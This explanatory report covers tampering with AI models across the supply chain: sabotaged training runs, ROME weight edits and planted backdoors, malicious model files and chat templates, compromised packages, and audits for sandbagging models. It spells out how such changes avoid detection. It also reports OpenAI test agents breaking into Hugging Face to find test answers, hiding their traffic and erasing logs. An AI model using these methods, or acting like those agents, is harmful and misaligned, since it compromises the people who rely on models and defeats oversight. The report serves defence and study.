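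Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle monitored the training in shifts and thought the problems were ordinary hardware faults. The colleagues say the intern was in the group chat about the faults and attended the daily meetings. On 30 July somebody noticed altered code in one machine's copy of PyTorch, the standard software for training models. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and the intern had used the machine. The intern said he had wanted to study the code. The team found the files the next day.

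Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026) warns that this is one side's account, and the intern had not publicly answered its details when the press reported them. But parts of his own account are hard to accept. LlamaGen used fewer than 100 GPUs, so it was an odd target for someone protesting about a colleague who hogged them. Freezing a job leaves its GPUs idle but still occupied, whereas stopping it would free them for other people. Reversing the direction of training doesn't free GPUs either. If the files are genuine and his, they show much more than five interruptions. But no independent examiner has published an analysis of them, and the reported ruling does not settle how long the sabotage lasted.

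The intern's job already gave him the access he needed. He led work on an image model that used over a thousand GPUs, so he had to log in to training machines and change their software. Researchers routinely patch PyTorch when they debug large runs. The colleagues say the shared storage also let team members write to each other's directories, which saved them from copying terabytes of data. 虎嗅 adds that the company's security staff were looking for outside intruders and data leaks, and nobody was watching for one researcher sabotaging another's experiment.

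### How sabotage passes for a bug

Training reduces the loss by moving the weights a short distance at a time. In its simplest form, a step is

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *θ*ₜ − *η* *g*ₜ

where *g*ₜ is the gradient, which points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and *η* sets the size of the step. Replacing the minus sign with a plus makes training climb instead of descend. That is a crude attack, and someone would notice it if it ran for long.

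Doubling the step size is less obvious. For example, a model with a single weight *θ* and a loss of *θ*² has a gradient of 2*θ*. With *η* = 0.6, each step multiplies the weight by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Starting from *θ* = 1, the loss goes from 1 to 0.04 to 0.0016. If altered code secretly uses 1.2, each step multiplies the weight by −1.4, and the loss goes from 1 to 1.96 to 3.84. An engineer would correctly suspect that the step size was too large, but the log would still show 0.6. The engineer might then lower the setting, see the run recover, and conclude that the original setting was a mistake.

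Rare failures are even harder to trace. Suppose each machine has a one-in-a-million chance of skipping a synchronisation at each step. A run on 100 machines will freeze about once in 10,000 steps, but an engineer who tries to reproduce the fault by running one machine for 10,000 steps will see it only about 1% of the time. Restarting the job clears the fault, as it would with a real hardware problem.

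Large training runs also fail so often for innocent reasons that one more freeze a day, even a deliberate one, would be hard to notice. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, or nearly eight a day, and attributes about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

### What logs and checkpoints reveal

The ByteDance team got its first real lead by comparing the code on a machine with the code that should have been there, and its second from the login records. Either check would have worked months earlier if anyone had suspected that a person was responsible. The file dates would not have helped if the intern had reset them, and the training log would not have helped because the altered program was writing it.

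A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's actual weights partway through training, usually with the other numbers needed to resume. An investigator can load one onto a machine with freshly installed software, run the next training step on the same data and compare the result with the suspect machine's. In the simple formula above, a doubled step changes the weights by twice the expected amount, and a reversed step changes them by the expected amount in the opposite direction. Real training software also keeps running averages of past gradients, so the investigator needs those from the checkpoint too.

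The original run is harder to replay. Teams may save checkpoints hundreds of steps apart, and tiny rounding differences between machines grow over those steps. If the order of the data depended on the clock and nobody recorded that order, the replay will train on different examples. The investigator can still run the clean and suspect machines side by side on the same new data, but a fault that appears once in 10,000 steps may not appear during the test.

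Replaying would also miss the alleged attack on LlamaGen, because a clean machine that used the same noisy text encoder would reproduce the same bad training. The investigator would have to check the encoder, which should have been easy here. Z Finance identifies it as flan-t5-xxl, which anyone can download again and compare.

Banerjee and Aarne do not analyze attacks that introduce bugs into training infrastructure, but they consider them plausible, especially during an arms race between the United States and China. The ByteDance case suggests that a dispute over GPUs can be enough to motivate sabotage.

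### Replacing the weights or training them a little more

After training, a model's weights are a large file. The most direct attack is to train a corrupted model elsewhere and replace the approved file with its weights. This attack suits someone who can deploy models but can't influence their training.

The intern's former colleagues at ByteDance allege a swap of this sort, though apparently to impress people and not to harm users. They say the model they tested every day, supposedly the product of the intern's image project, was really PixArt, which anyone can download. The software allegedly added the word "City" to each request so that a colleague who typed the same request into PixArt would get a different picture. 虎嗅 points out that there is no public technical evidence for this. If it did happen, specialists used the wrong model every day without realising, because they judged it by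 its pictures.

Someone who wants to keep most of the original model can instead fine-tune it briefly. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to harmful requests with ten examples, for less than $0.20. An engineer at the insurer could do the same to the company's model on the company's servers, with nobody screening the examples.

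An insider can alter a model's behavior without changing its main weights file, so a check of that file alone would miss the change. A common technique called LoRA leaves each large weight matrix *W* alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, *BA*. The serving code can load the thin matrices from a separate file. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, thin matrices of width 8 hold 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in *W*.

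### Editing one stored fact

A targeted edit to a model's weights doesn't require the usual further training on examples. The best-known method is ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. After one of their edits, a model's output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

They first found where a model stores such facts. They scrambled the name of the subject in a sentence so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored its internal signals one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Those signals tended to be in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. There, a matrix *W* works somewhat like a lookup table. It takes a vector *k*, the key, which represents the subject, and produces a vector *v*, the value, which carries information about the subject.

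To change the fact, ROME first computes the key *k*\* for the Eiffel Tower. It then searches for a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Rome". Finally, it replaces *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

The first bracket is the difference between the value the attacker wants and the value the matrix now gives. *C*, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia, summarises which keys occur in ordinary text. It steers the change away from directions that other facts use heavily. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. A column multiplied by a row gives a matrix of rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row.

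A matrix with two rows shows the effect. Let *C* be the identity matrix, so that it drops out, and let

*W* = [2 0; 0 3], *k*\* = (1, 0), *v*\* = (0, 4)

with the semicolon marking a new row. At present *Wk*\* = (2, 0), so the gap is (−2, 4). Multiplying the gap by the row (1, 0) and adding the result to *W* gives

*W*′ = [2 0; 0 3] + [−2 0; 4 0] = [0 0; 4 3]

| Key | Value before | Value after |
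|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited fact | (2, 0) | (0, 4) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated fact | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| (0.6, 0.8), a partly related fact | (1.2, 2.4) | (0, 4.8) |

The edited fact gets exactly the value the attacker chose, and the unrelated fact stays the same. The partly related fact also changes, in proportion to how much its key overlaps with the edited key. In the same way, changing the Eiffel Tower's location in a real model might also affect its answers about other Paris landmarks.

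In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, the matrix that ROME edits has 4,096 × 16,384 entries, about 67 million, or roughly 1.1% of the model. Most of these entries change slightly, but 20,480 numbers (4,096 + 16,384) are enough to describe the whole change.

### PoisonGPT and later editing attacks

In 2023 Mithril Security used ROME to edit GPT-J so that it said Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. In this demonstration, called *PoisonGPT*, the model's answers to other questions still appeared normal. The company also uploaded the edited model to a public hub under a name that imitated the original developer's.

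On ToxiGen, a test of how well models recognise hateful language, the edited and original models differed by only 0.1 percentage points in accuracy. That is weaker evidence of stealth than it looks, because a test of hateful language has no reason to pick up a false claim about the moon landing. It does show that a company can't rely on a general benchmark to find one altered fact. (Mithril was developing a product for proving where a model came from.)

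An edit can also install a backdoor. *BadEdit* (Li and colleagues, 2024) needed only 15 examples to make GPT models respond to a trigger, with a success rate of up to 100% and little effect on ordinary inputs. The attack takes far fewer examples than the 250 documents in the pre-training experiment, but it requires write access to the weights.

Canyu Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, edited false and biased statements into several models. The edits barely changed the models' scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. But one biased sentence could make a model more biased in general, including about groups the sentence didn't mention. An attacker who wanted a narrow effect might therefore get a broader one that is easier to notice.

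Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* that a single ROME edit could occasionally wreck a model, sharply raising its perplexity and greatly lowering its benchmark scores. *The Fall of ROME*, their later paper, traced the collapses to an inconsistency in how the software computed keys, which could bring the denominator in the formula close to zero and make the change to the matrix enormous. Computing the keys consistently prevented the collapses, so a competent attacker can avoid this sign of tampering.

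### Bit flips in memory

An attacker can also change weights while they are in use, without editing the file. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge. In an attack called Rowhammer, repeatedly reading the same rows of a chip can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until a 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse.

One flipped bit can matter a great deal because of how computers store weights. A common 16-bit format has five bits for the exponent, which sets a number's scale. Changing the highest of these bits from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768. As the result passes through later layers, it can outweigh all the other values.

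Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed in *GPUHammer* that an attacker can flip bits in a graphics card's memory. The attacker shares the card with the victim, as customers of some cloud services do, and runs a program without administrator rights. On an Nvidia A6000, they produced eight bit flips across four banks of memory. A single flip reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. They saw no flips on an A100, a data-centre card with a different type of memory.

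Nvidia recommends turning on error correction, which repairs single flipped bits but slowed the A6000 by up to 10% in the researchers' tests. On the insurer's servers, an attacker would first need permission to run programs, and an insider with that permission could probably find an easier way to do damage.

A drop in accuracy to 0.1% would be hard to miss, but more selective attacks are possible in principle. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson et al., 2024) showed that flipping fewer than 25 carefully chosen bits could make a language model stop refusing harmful requests. The attacker has to know the weights to choose the bits, and Rowhammer flips only those that happen to be vulnerable. *GPUBreach* (2026), from the Toronto group behind GPUHammer, gets around part of this problem. It flips bits in the tables that control which program may use which part of the GPU's memory. This lets the attacker read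 and write other programs' data, so they could change any weights they chose.

### How visible a weight edit is

Banerjee and Aarne give direct changes to weights a low priority because they think such changes leave "clear forensic signatures". For example, pruning sets many weights to zero, which anyone inspecting them can see. Adding random noise raises the loss well above the value developers recorded for each saved checkpoint. RAND takes nearly the opposite view, comparing altered weights to altered source code and warning of silent misbehaviour that is hard to detect.

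Banerjee and Aarne are mostly right about the two examples. Both make a model generally worse, which they call sabotage. A targeted edit is subversion, and the average loss is a poor way to detect it. If an edit affects a share *s* of the tokens in a test and raises their loss by *d*, the average rises by only *s* × *d*. An edit that affects one token in a million and raises its loss by 10 adds 0.00001 to the average. Variation between sets of test documents would easily hide that increase.

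With a trusted copy of the weights, however, the edit is easy to spot. Subtracting one file from the other gives zero everywhere except in a single matrix, where the difference has rank one. Ordinary training would almost never produce this pattern. The comparison would also expose a whole-file swap or a fine-tune, though the purpose of the change would be harder to infer from the difference.

A ROME edit may be detectable even without a copy of the original weights. Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Rank-One Model Edits*, found distinctive patterns in the edited matrices. They could identify the inserted answer from the edited weights with more than 95% accuracy, without knowing the question. This supports Banerjee and Aarne, but the method relies on patterns left by a known editing technique. An attacker could spread the edit over several layers or fine-tune the model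 slightly afterwards, and it isn't clear how much of the pattern would survive.

Noise can also go unnoticed if it is in a part that nobody measures. In the former colleagues' account of LlamaGen, the noise was in the text encoder, while the team was watching the loss of the image model it was training. That loss would have been poor from the start of each affected run, with no sudden jump to draw attention to the encoder. Bit flips in memory leave the file unchanged, so restarting the server reloads the correct weights and removes the evidence.

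Banerjee and Aarne write about frontier developers, who have a long series of checkpoints to compare. The insurer has less to compare, and its own extra training may have legitimately changed almost every weight in the developer's original. The useful comparison is therefore with a copy saved the day that training finished, provided the attacker couldn't edit that copy too.

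## Tampering with model files, hubs and software packages

The insurer can compare its weights with the copy it first downloaded, but this won't reveal tampering that happened before the download. Most companies that run an open-weight model get it from a hub, a website where anyone can publish models and datasets. The best-known hub is Hugging Face. The download is a folder of files, several of which can change how the assistant behaves.

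### From the publisher's name to the running service

An engineer at the insurer requests the model by a name that combines the publisher's name and the model's. The loading library, a software package that reads such folders, downloads whatever the hub has under that name. It reads the settings to learn the model's dimensions, then fills in the weights. It also loads the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. When a question arrives, the chat template combines the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the new message into one text. The tokenizer turns that text into numbers for the model, then turns the numbers the model produces back into words.

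| Part | What a tamperer could change | Can it run code on the server? |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's name | Which files the engineer receives | Only through those files |
| Weights | Any of the model's behaviour | Yes in the pickle format, no in safetensors |
| Custom model code | Anything the server's account may do | Yes, if the engineer allows it |
| Tokenizer | Which words the model reads, or which words the user sees | Normally not |
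| Chat template | Instructions that the model receives and the user doesn't see | Normally not |
| Adapter (a small add-on to the weights) | Any of the model's behaviour | Depends on the format, as with weights |
| Loading library and other packages | Everything above | Yes |

The tokenizer is the least obvious of these. Suppose a tamperer swaps its numbers for "covered" and "excluded", and each word is a single token. If a clause says burst pipes are covered, the model receives it as "excluded". The model answers "excluded", which the same swap turns back into "covered". The two errors cancel when the model copies from its input, but not when it relies on what it learned in training. A tamperer who changed only the step that turns numbers back into words would reverse both kinds of answer.

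A model file that runs code when a library loads it can do harm before anyone queries the model. The code can copy passwords or connect to the attacker's computer, and ordinary security tools look for this. A file without malicious code can still contain a model that misbehaves, but that model harms the insurer only if a person or program acts on its output.

Coding agents blur this distinction because they run commands that the model writes. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's machine. In such a case, a scan of the weights file would not find the malicious program, because the model writes it later.

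### Pickle and safetensors

Pickle is Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that a small interpreter follows to rebuild the object. These instructions can import and call functions, including ones that have nothing to do with models. Loading a pickle file from a stranger therefore means running that person's code, which Python's documentation warns against.

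PyTorch saved models as pickles for years. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, its loader accepts only weights and a short list of permitted object types unless the engineer allows others. Earlier versions offered this restriction as an option, but a flaw let a malicious file bypass it.

Hubs also scan pickles for suspicious function names. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that the scanner had failed to flag. Their files were broken partway through, which disrupted the scan, but when the files were loaded, the interpreter ran the malicious instructions before it reached the break.

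Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed, does away with the interpreter. The file starts with a header that lists each block of weights, with its name, number type, dimensions and position. Everything after the header is plain numbers. A block with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns of two-byte numbers must occupy

4,096 × 4,096 × 2 = 33,554,432 bytes

and the loader rejects the file if the positions in the header don't match. It has no way of knowing whether the 16.8 million numbers in that block are the ones the developer computed. A swapped model, a malicious fine-tune or a single edited fact loads as smoothly as the original.

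The format also doesn't protect the other files in the folder. Models with an unusual design often come with their own Python file, which Hugging Face's loading library runs only if the engineer turns on an option to trust it. Publishers often instruct engineers to turn this option on. Such a file could also interfere with the insurer's own fine-tuning, for instance by making the model memorise passwords that occur in the training data.

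Even Hugging Face's service for converting pickles to safetensors created an opening for attackers, because it had to load each pickle to convert it. In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that a malicious pickle could take over the converter and use its identity to propose altered files to other publishers. A publisher would probably have trusted a proposal from the hub's own conversion bot.

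### Hidden instructions in the chat template

A chat template is a short program that puts the system prompt and messages in order and marks whose turn it is. It can also contain conditions, because models need different layouts when they handle tools or images. An attacker can add a condition that inserts a sentence of the attacker's choosing when the latest message contains a certain phrase.

In the formula *C* = *A*(*I*, *H*, *p*, *q*), the template is part of *A*, the mechanism that assembles the model's input. A tampered template can add an instruction even when the insurer's system prompt *I* matches its approved copy word for word and the weights match the developer's. For example, whenever a claim names a particular repair firm, the template might add a statement that an inspector has already approved the work. If the company logs messages before the template processes them, the log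 won't contain that statement.

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, Fogel and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors hidden in chat templates on 18 models from seven families. When the trigger was present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%, and the models inserted links chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. Without the trigger, they performed as before. The altered files passed all of Hugging Face's automatic scans.

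This backdoor requires no model training and no graphics processor. Like a poisoned system prompt, it is easier to find than a backdoor in the weights, and a condition that mentions one repair firm has no innocent explanation. But somebody has to read the template to find it, and templates for models that use tools can run to more than a hundred lines. A faulty template isn't proof of an attack, because people who repackage models sometimes include the wrong one by mistake. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also notes that benign failures in a model's pipeline can produce behaviour that resembles a backdoor.

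Whether a template can run code depends on the library that reads it. In 2024 researchers found that llama-cpp-python, a popular package for running models on ordinary computers, processed templates without a sandbox, so a malicious template could run commands. After the fix, the same template could only insert text.

### Reusing an abandoned publisher's name

PoisonGPT, the edited model described earlier, relied on people mistaking one publisher's name for another. Criminals have used the same trick. *Fake OpenAI privacy filter Hugging Face attack* (2026) describes an imitation of an OpenAI model whose loading script installed a program that stole information from Windows machines.

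An attacker can take over an abandoned model name, which works even when users read the name correctly. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks described this method in 2025 as model namespace reuse. When a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, the account name can become available again. Whoever registers it next can upload a different model under the same two-part name (publisher and model), which older software may still request. A similar problem arises when a publisher transfers a model to a new owner. The hub forwards requests from the old address to the new one, but the forwarding stops if somebody else recreates the old address.

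The researchers found abandoned names among the models that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry offered to customers. They registered some of these names and uploaded models containing their own code, which ran when they deployed the models through the two services. Google began scanning for abandoned models after the researchers reported the problem.

A server that already has the old model in memory is safe until it downloads the model again. If the insurer sets up a second server, or an automatic process rebuilds the first, the new download may request the model by name and fetch the wrong one. Hugging Face gives every version of a folder its own identifier. An engineer who specifies the identifier as well as the name will get an error from the new owner's folder instead of the wrong model. The insurer can also avoid the problem by keeping a private copy of the model.

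### Amazon Q: a destructive instruction in an official update

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that programmers install as an extension to their editor. Amazon develops the extension in a public code repository, where outsiders may propose changes but not make them. According to Amazon's security bulletin, in July 2025 an outsider added code to the repository using an overly permissive access token in the automatic build system. Amazon's release process then included the code in version 1.84.0 and sent it to users as an official update.

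The added code was meant to start the AI agent on the user's computer and instruct it, in English, to delete the user's files and cloud resources. 404 Media, which first reported the incident, said the extension had been installed more than 950,000 times, although that total includes people who never received the altered version. Amazon withdrew that version and said that a syntax error had stopped the code from running and that no customer had lost anything. The intruder told 404 Media that the error was deliberate and that the aim was to embarrass Amazon over its security. The public evidence doesn't show whether the error was deliberate, but either way the error, rather than Amazon's review, protected users.

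The text of this attack resembled a prompt attack, but the attacker used write access to put it in a package that users had good reason to trust. The agent would have received it as a command from the program that controls it. Conventional scanners look for code that is known to delete files, but the destructive part of this attack was an English sentence, and the agent would have chosen the commands itself. How much the agent could have destroyed depended on what each programmer had allowed it to do.

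### LiteLLM: a package that stole credentials

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. It often runs as a gateway in front of those models, so its host machine tends to hold the access keys for all of them. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index that Python programmers install packages from.

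LiteLLM's maintainers traced the compromise to Trivy, a security scanner that ran in their build process. Attackers had tampered with Trivy a few days earlier, which gave them a way to get LiteLLM's publishing credentials. The insurer could therefore have been harmed by a break-in at its supplier's supplier, whose software it had never installed.

In version 1.82.7, the malicious code ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python reads every time it starts, so the code ran even if nobody used LiteLLM. The code collected passwords, cloud credentials, encryption keys and the settings where programs keep their access keys, and sent them to a server the attackers controlled.

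A bug in the malicious code exposed it. The code started a new copy of Python, which read the same file and started another, until a machine belonging to an engineer at FutureSearch, an AI company, ran out of memory. Another tool had installed LiteLLM as a component, without the engineer choosing it. PyPI blocked the altered versions the same day.

This attack changed no model, prompt or database entry, and the assistants behind an infected gateway could have kept giving correct answers. But the stolen credentials could include the password to a retrieval database or to a publisher's account on a hub, which would give the thief the write access that the attacks in earlier sections require.

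### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got into other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's, to look for the answers to the test. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and that OpenAI acknowledged its models' involvement on 21 July.

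The worst outcome for a hub would be an altered model that thousands of customers then download. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that the company had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that it hosts for users), but was still assessing the effect on partners' and customers' data. On 27 July the company published a much fuller technical report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to the report's summary, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to the test, and the only customer records they read were technical data about searches.

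The agents reached much more than the five datasets. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an analysis of the report, lists an internal database, service credentials, production clusters (groups of servers that run the site) and a small set of code repositories. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations on the stores for credentials and cluster keys, but the agents still opened one secret object containing 136 keys. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes what the company checked for tampering.

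| Store | What the agents obtained | What the company found |
|---|---|---|
| Customer datasets | Access to five | No other customer datasets affected |
| Database behind the dataset server | Read access | No write from the servers examined |
| Internal code repositories | Write permission on a small set | No unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes |
| Software images and published packages | Not reported | All matched their expected digests |
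| Public models and Spaces | Not reported | No evidence of tampering |

A digest is a short string computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the digest. A match is strong evidence that a package hasn't changed since the company recorded its digest, provided the intruder couldn't alter the record. It doesn't show that the package was clean when the company recorded the digest. If an intruder changes the source code first, the build system produces an altered package and records a valid digest for it. The check on packages therefore depends on the check on code. According to noze, the agents had write permission for the code and opened a proposal to change it in order to probe the build system. The company found no unauthorised change that had gone through.

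According to noze, the agents never wrote to the database, but *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says only that no writes came from the servers the company examined. This more careful wording leaves open the possibility that an intruder used another server. The same analysis calls these "bounded findings" and points out that finding no unauthorised packages doesn't rule out write access.

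All of these findings rest on incomplete records. The roughly 17,600 actions in the report are those that investigators could recover. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after working out the encoding. The agents also spent part of the last day removing traces of their activity. None of this suggests that they altered a model, but the gaps in the records make the lack of evidence of tampering less conclusive.

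How much a customer can learn from it about a particular model depends on the method used. Comparing every model's digest with a record from before 9 July would be close to conclusive, if the agents couldn't reach that record. Searching the logs for suspicious uploads would be weaker evidence, for the reasons just given. A customer who downloaded a model in June can make the digest comparison for that model without relying on Hugging Face.

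Outside specialists worked on the investigation, but the published account comes from the victim. noze noted that no independent forensic confirmation had appeared. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI's promised report and an outside assessment were still to come in mid-August.

The best reason to believe the finding may be that the agents were looking for test answers, which they would not have found by rewriting someone else's model. Adrien Carreira, a co-author of the technical report, told Forlini that every destructive command the agents sent to the cloud service was in a mode that simulates an action without performing it. That is reassuring about July 2026, but an attacker who wanted to alter code and obtained the same write permissions could at least have tried.

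### Backdoored models for thirty dollars

In 2026 several researchers tried to measure how little it takes to plant a backdoor in a popular open-weight model. Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, published by AISLE, a company that sells AI security software, gives the most detailed account. Working alone, Mada trained one adapter for each of five models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, with between 8 and 117 billion weights. Each model was meant to repair security flaws in code as usual, but also to insert a line written by Mada if the code belonged to Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. The inserted line only printed a harmless message.

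Most of the training runs used 2,500 examples, of which 802 showed a correct repair to Linux code with the extra line added. Another 787 showed the same kinds of repair without the line, in other programs in the same language, including other operating systems. Like Lamerton and Roger's counterexamples, these examples taught the model to react to Linux rather than to similar programs. The rest were repairs in other languages and real repairs from AISLE's own testing. Training took from 14 minutes to a few hours on one graphics processor and cost about $30.

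The five models added the line in all 613 tests on Linux code and in none of the 328 tests on other code. They also made the correct repair every time, so a reviewer who checked only whether the flaw was gone would have approved the change.

These perfect scores come from a narrow test. Of the 613 Linux tests, 463 used code that Mada had kept out of training, but that code came from just four files. The prompts also included each file's path, and a path such as that of Linux's USB driver reveals that the code is from Linux. Mada says that the models recognised Linux from both the paths and the style of the code, but reports no test without the paths, so the style may have contributed little. A fixed line is also much easier to learn than a subtle security flaw suited to each new file. Mada's claim that a model could learn the harder task too is plausible, but this experiment doesn't test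 it.

Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, needed even fewer examples. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that she first trained a model to change its JavaScript coding conventions, even when told not to. When that worked, she tried a backdoor, and after ten poisoned examples the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on the machine running it. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

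Larger models were easier to compromise, which agrees with part of what Bowen and colleagues found with poisoned fine-tuning data. Digital Trends gives no success rate and doesn't describe the trigger, so the figures of ten examples and Mada's 802 may not be for the same task. Teaching a model to write a certain flaw is simpler than teaching it to write that flaw for one project and never for similar ones.

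In early 2025, *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* described BadSeek, a model that added an attacker's script to web pages and classified any email from one domain as safe. Its author used fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* reports a similar exercise on a small model from Alibaba. The researchers used an adapter and then merged it into the main weights, which eliminated the separate file that an engineer could have noticed and removed.

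A comparison with the original model would still reveal the change, but many publishers alter the weights openly. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) counts over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has altered the weights to stop the model from refusing requests. Individuals upload most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Every one differs from its original, so the difference alone doesn't show whether the change also includes a backdoor.

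Semgrep has argued from results like these that nobody can audit AI supply chains, because weights can't be usefully inspected. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* agrees that customers should ask where a model came from, but objects to treating this as a problem of reading the weights. It argues that customers need evidence of how the developer trained the model and proof that nobody has changed the file since. Such proof would protect against a stranger who alters the model on its way to the customer, but not against a developer who planted a backdoor before release, a possibility that Mada raises.

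### What attackers have used so far

The only people known to have planted backdoors in the weights of downloadable language models did so to show that it was possible. PoisonGPT, which Mada gives as an example of the danger having already materialised "in the wild", was one of these demonstrations. Criminals, however, have repeatedly attacked packages and credentials. Besides LiteLLM and the fake privacy filter, NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes Miasma, a self-spreading program that in June 2026 used hijacked publishing credentials to release altered versions of 32 packages under a Red Hat name. The packages carried valid integrity signatures because the attackers had released them through the official publishing system. Two days later, a second wave hit 57 more packages.

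Malicious model files on hubs fit the same pattern. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the software company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or fewer than one in 2,500. Those files attack the computer that loads them, and the model serves mainly as bait.

Attackers have good reasons for this preference. Stolen credentials are useful within minutes, whoever the victim is. A backdoor in the weights is useful only if somebody adopts that model, uses it for the right kind of work, triggers the backdoor and acts on the output without checking it, and if the attacker is in a position to benefit. The demonstrations cost only $30 a model, which strengthens this explanation because difficulty can't be what holds criminals back.

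The record is also biased, however, because scanners recognise malicious code far better than malicious weights. Suppose investigators discover one backdoored model in every hundred that exist. If there were 300 on the hubs, the chance of finding none of them would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so an empty record would be unlikely but not astonishing. With 100 of them, the chance of finding none would be about 37%. The one-in-a-hundred rate is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real one. A state that planted a backdoor for use in a crisis would also leave it untouched until then, and there would be no loss for anyone to investigate.

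Known incidents therefore strongly support the view that real attackers still go after packages and credentials, but they are much weaker evidence of what is on the hubs. The view is still a sensible guide to what the insurer should fix first. A thief with a publisher's credentials can replace its weights as easily as its code, so protecting credentials also closes one of the main routes for a backdoored model to reach the insurer under a trusted name.

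## Detecting a model or database that has been altered

Comparing a file with an approved copy shows whether it has changed since approval, but not whether it was sound when it was approved. If the publisher of the insurer's model planted a backdoor before release, every download will match the original. If a dishonest clerk wrote the guidance note on burst pipes, there is no honest version to compare it with. In such cases an examiner has to judge the model or record itself.

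The insurer can't screen the training data because it never sees its supplier's data, and filters can miss poison as subtle as Phantom Transfer's. An examiner must therefore work from the finished model, by testing its behaviour, trying to reconstruct the trigger of any backdoor, or reading its internal activity while it runs. Banerjee and Aarne consider this kind of auditing significantly underdeveloped, like the other defences they review.

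### Testing what the model does

Behavioural testing requires only sending the model questions and reading its answers, so it works even on a model rented over the internet. It finds faults that show up often or that someone thought to ask about, so it tends to miss backdoors.

Researchers test auditors with a game in which one team hides something in a model and another team, which doesn't know what it is, looks for it. Anthropic ran such a game in 2025, and it inspired *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). That study added models that had nothing wrong with them but were designed to look suspicious, so that false alarms would also count against the auditors.

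A red team prepared five models for auditors to examine. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which is the reverse of a usual backdoor. The other three were sound but had distracting quirks, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine internal signals. They classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two password-locked models and flagging all three sound ones. In the second phase, they had 80 more hours and could also train the models on a few correct answers, and they classified two correctly. Flagging every model would have given two correct answers, and flagging none would have given three.

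The red team trained its altered models to imitate the answers of a genuinely weaker model, which made their mistakes look genuine and the models harder to catch. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both altered models, but it sometimes improved the unaltered models too, so an improvement didn't prove tampering. The method also requires knowing which task to train on. It may not help with a backdoor that adds a malicious action, since ordinary training didn't make the data-leaking agents described earlier any less dangerous. The game involved only five models and one team of auditors, so it can't provide a general detection rate.

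Examiners can also monitor what an agent does. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, recorded 1,198 runs of agents built on six models. In half of them, the agent had malicious examples in its instructions or used tampered tools. A classifier used 51 measurements of each run, such as how long the steps took, how many files the agent read and how much data it produced.

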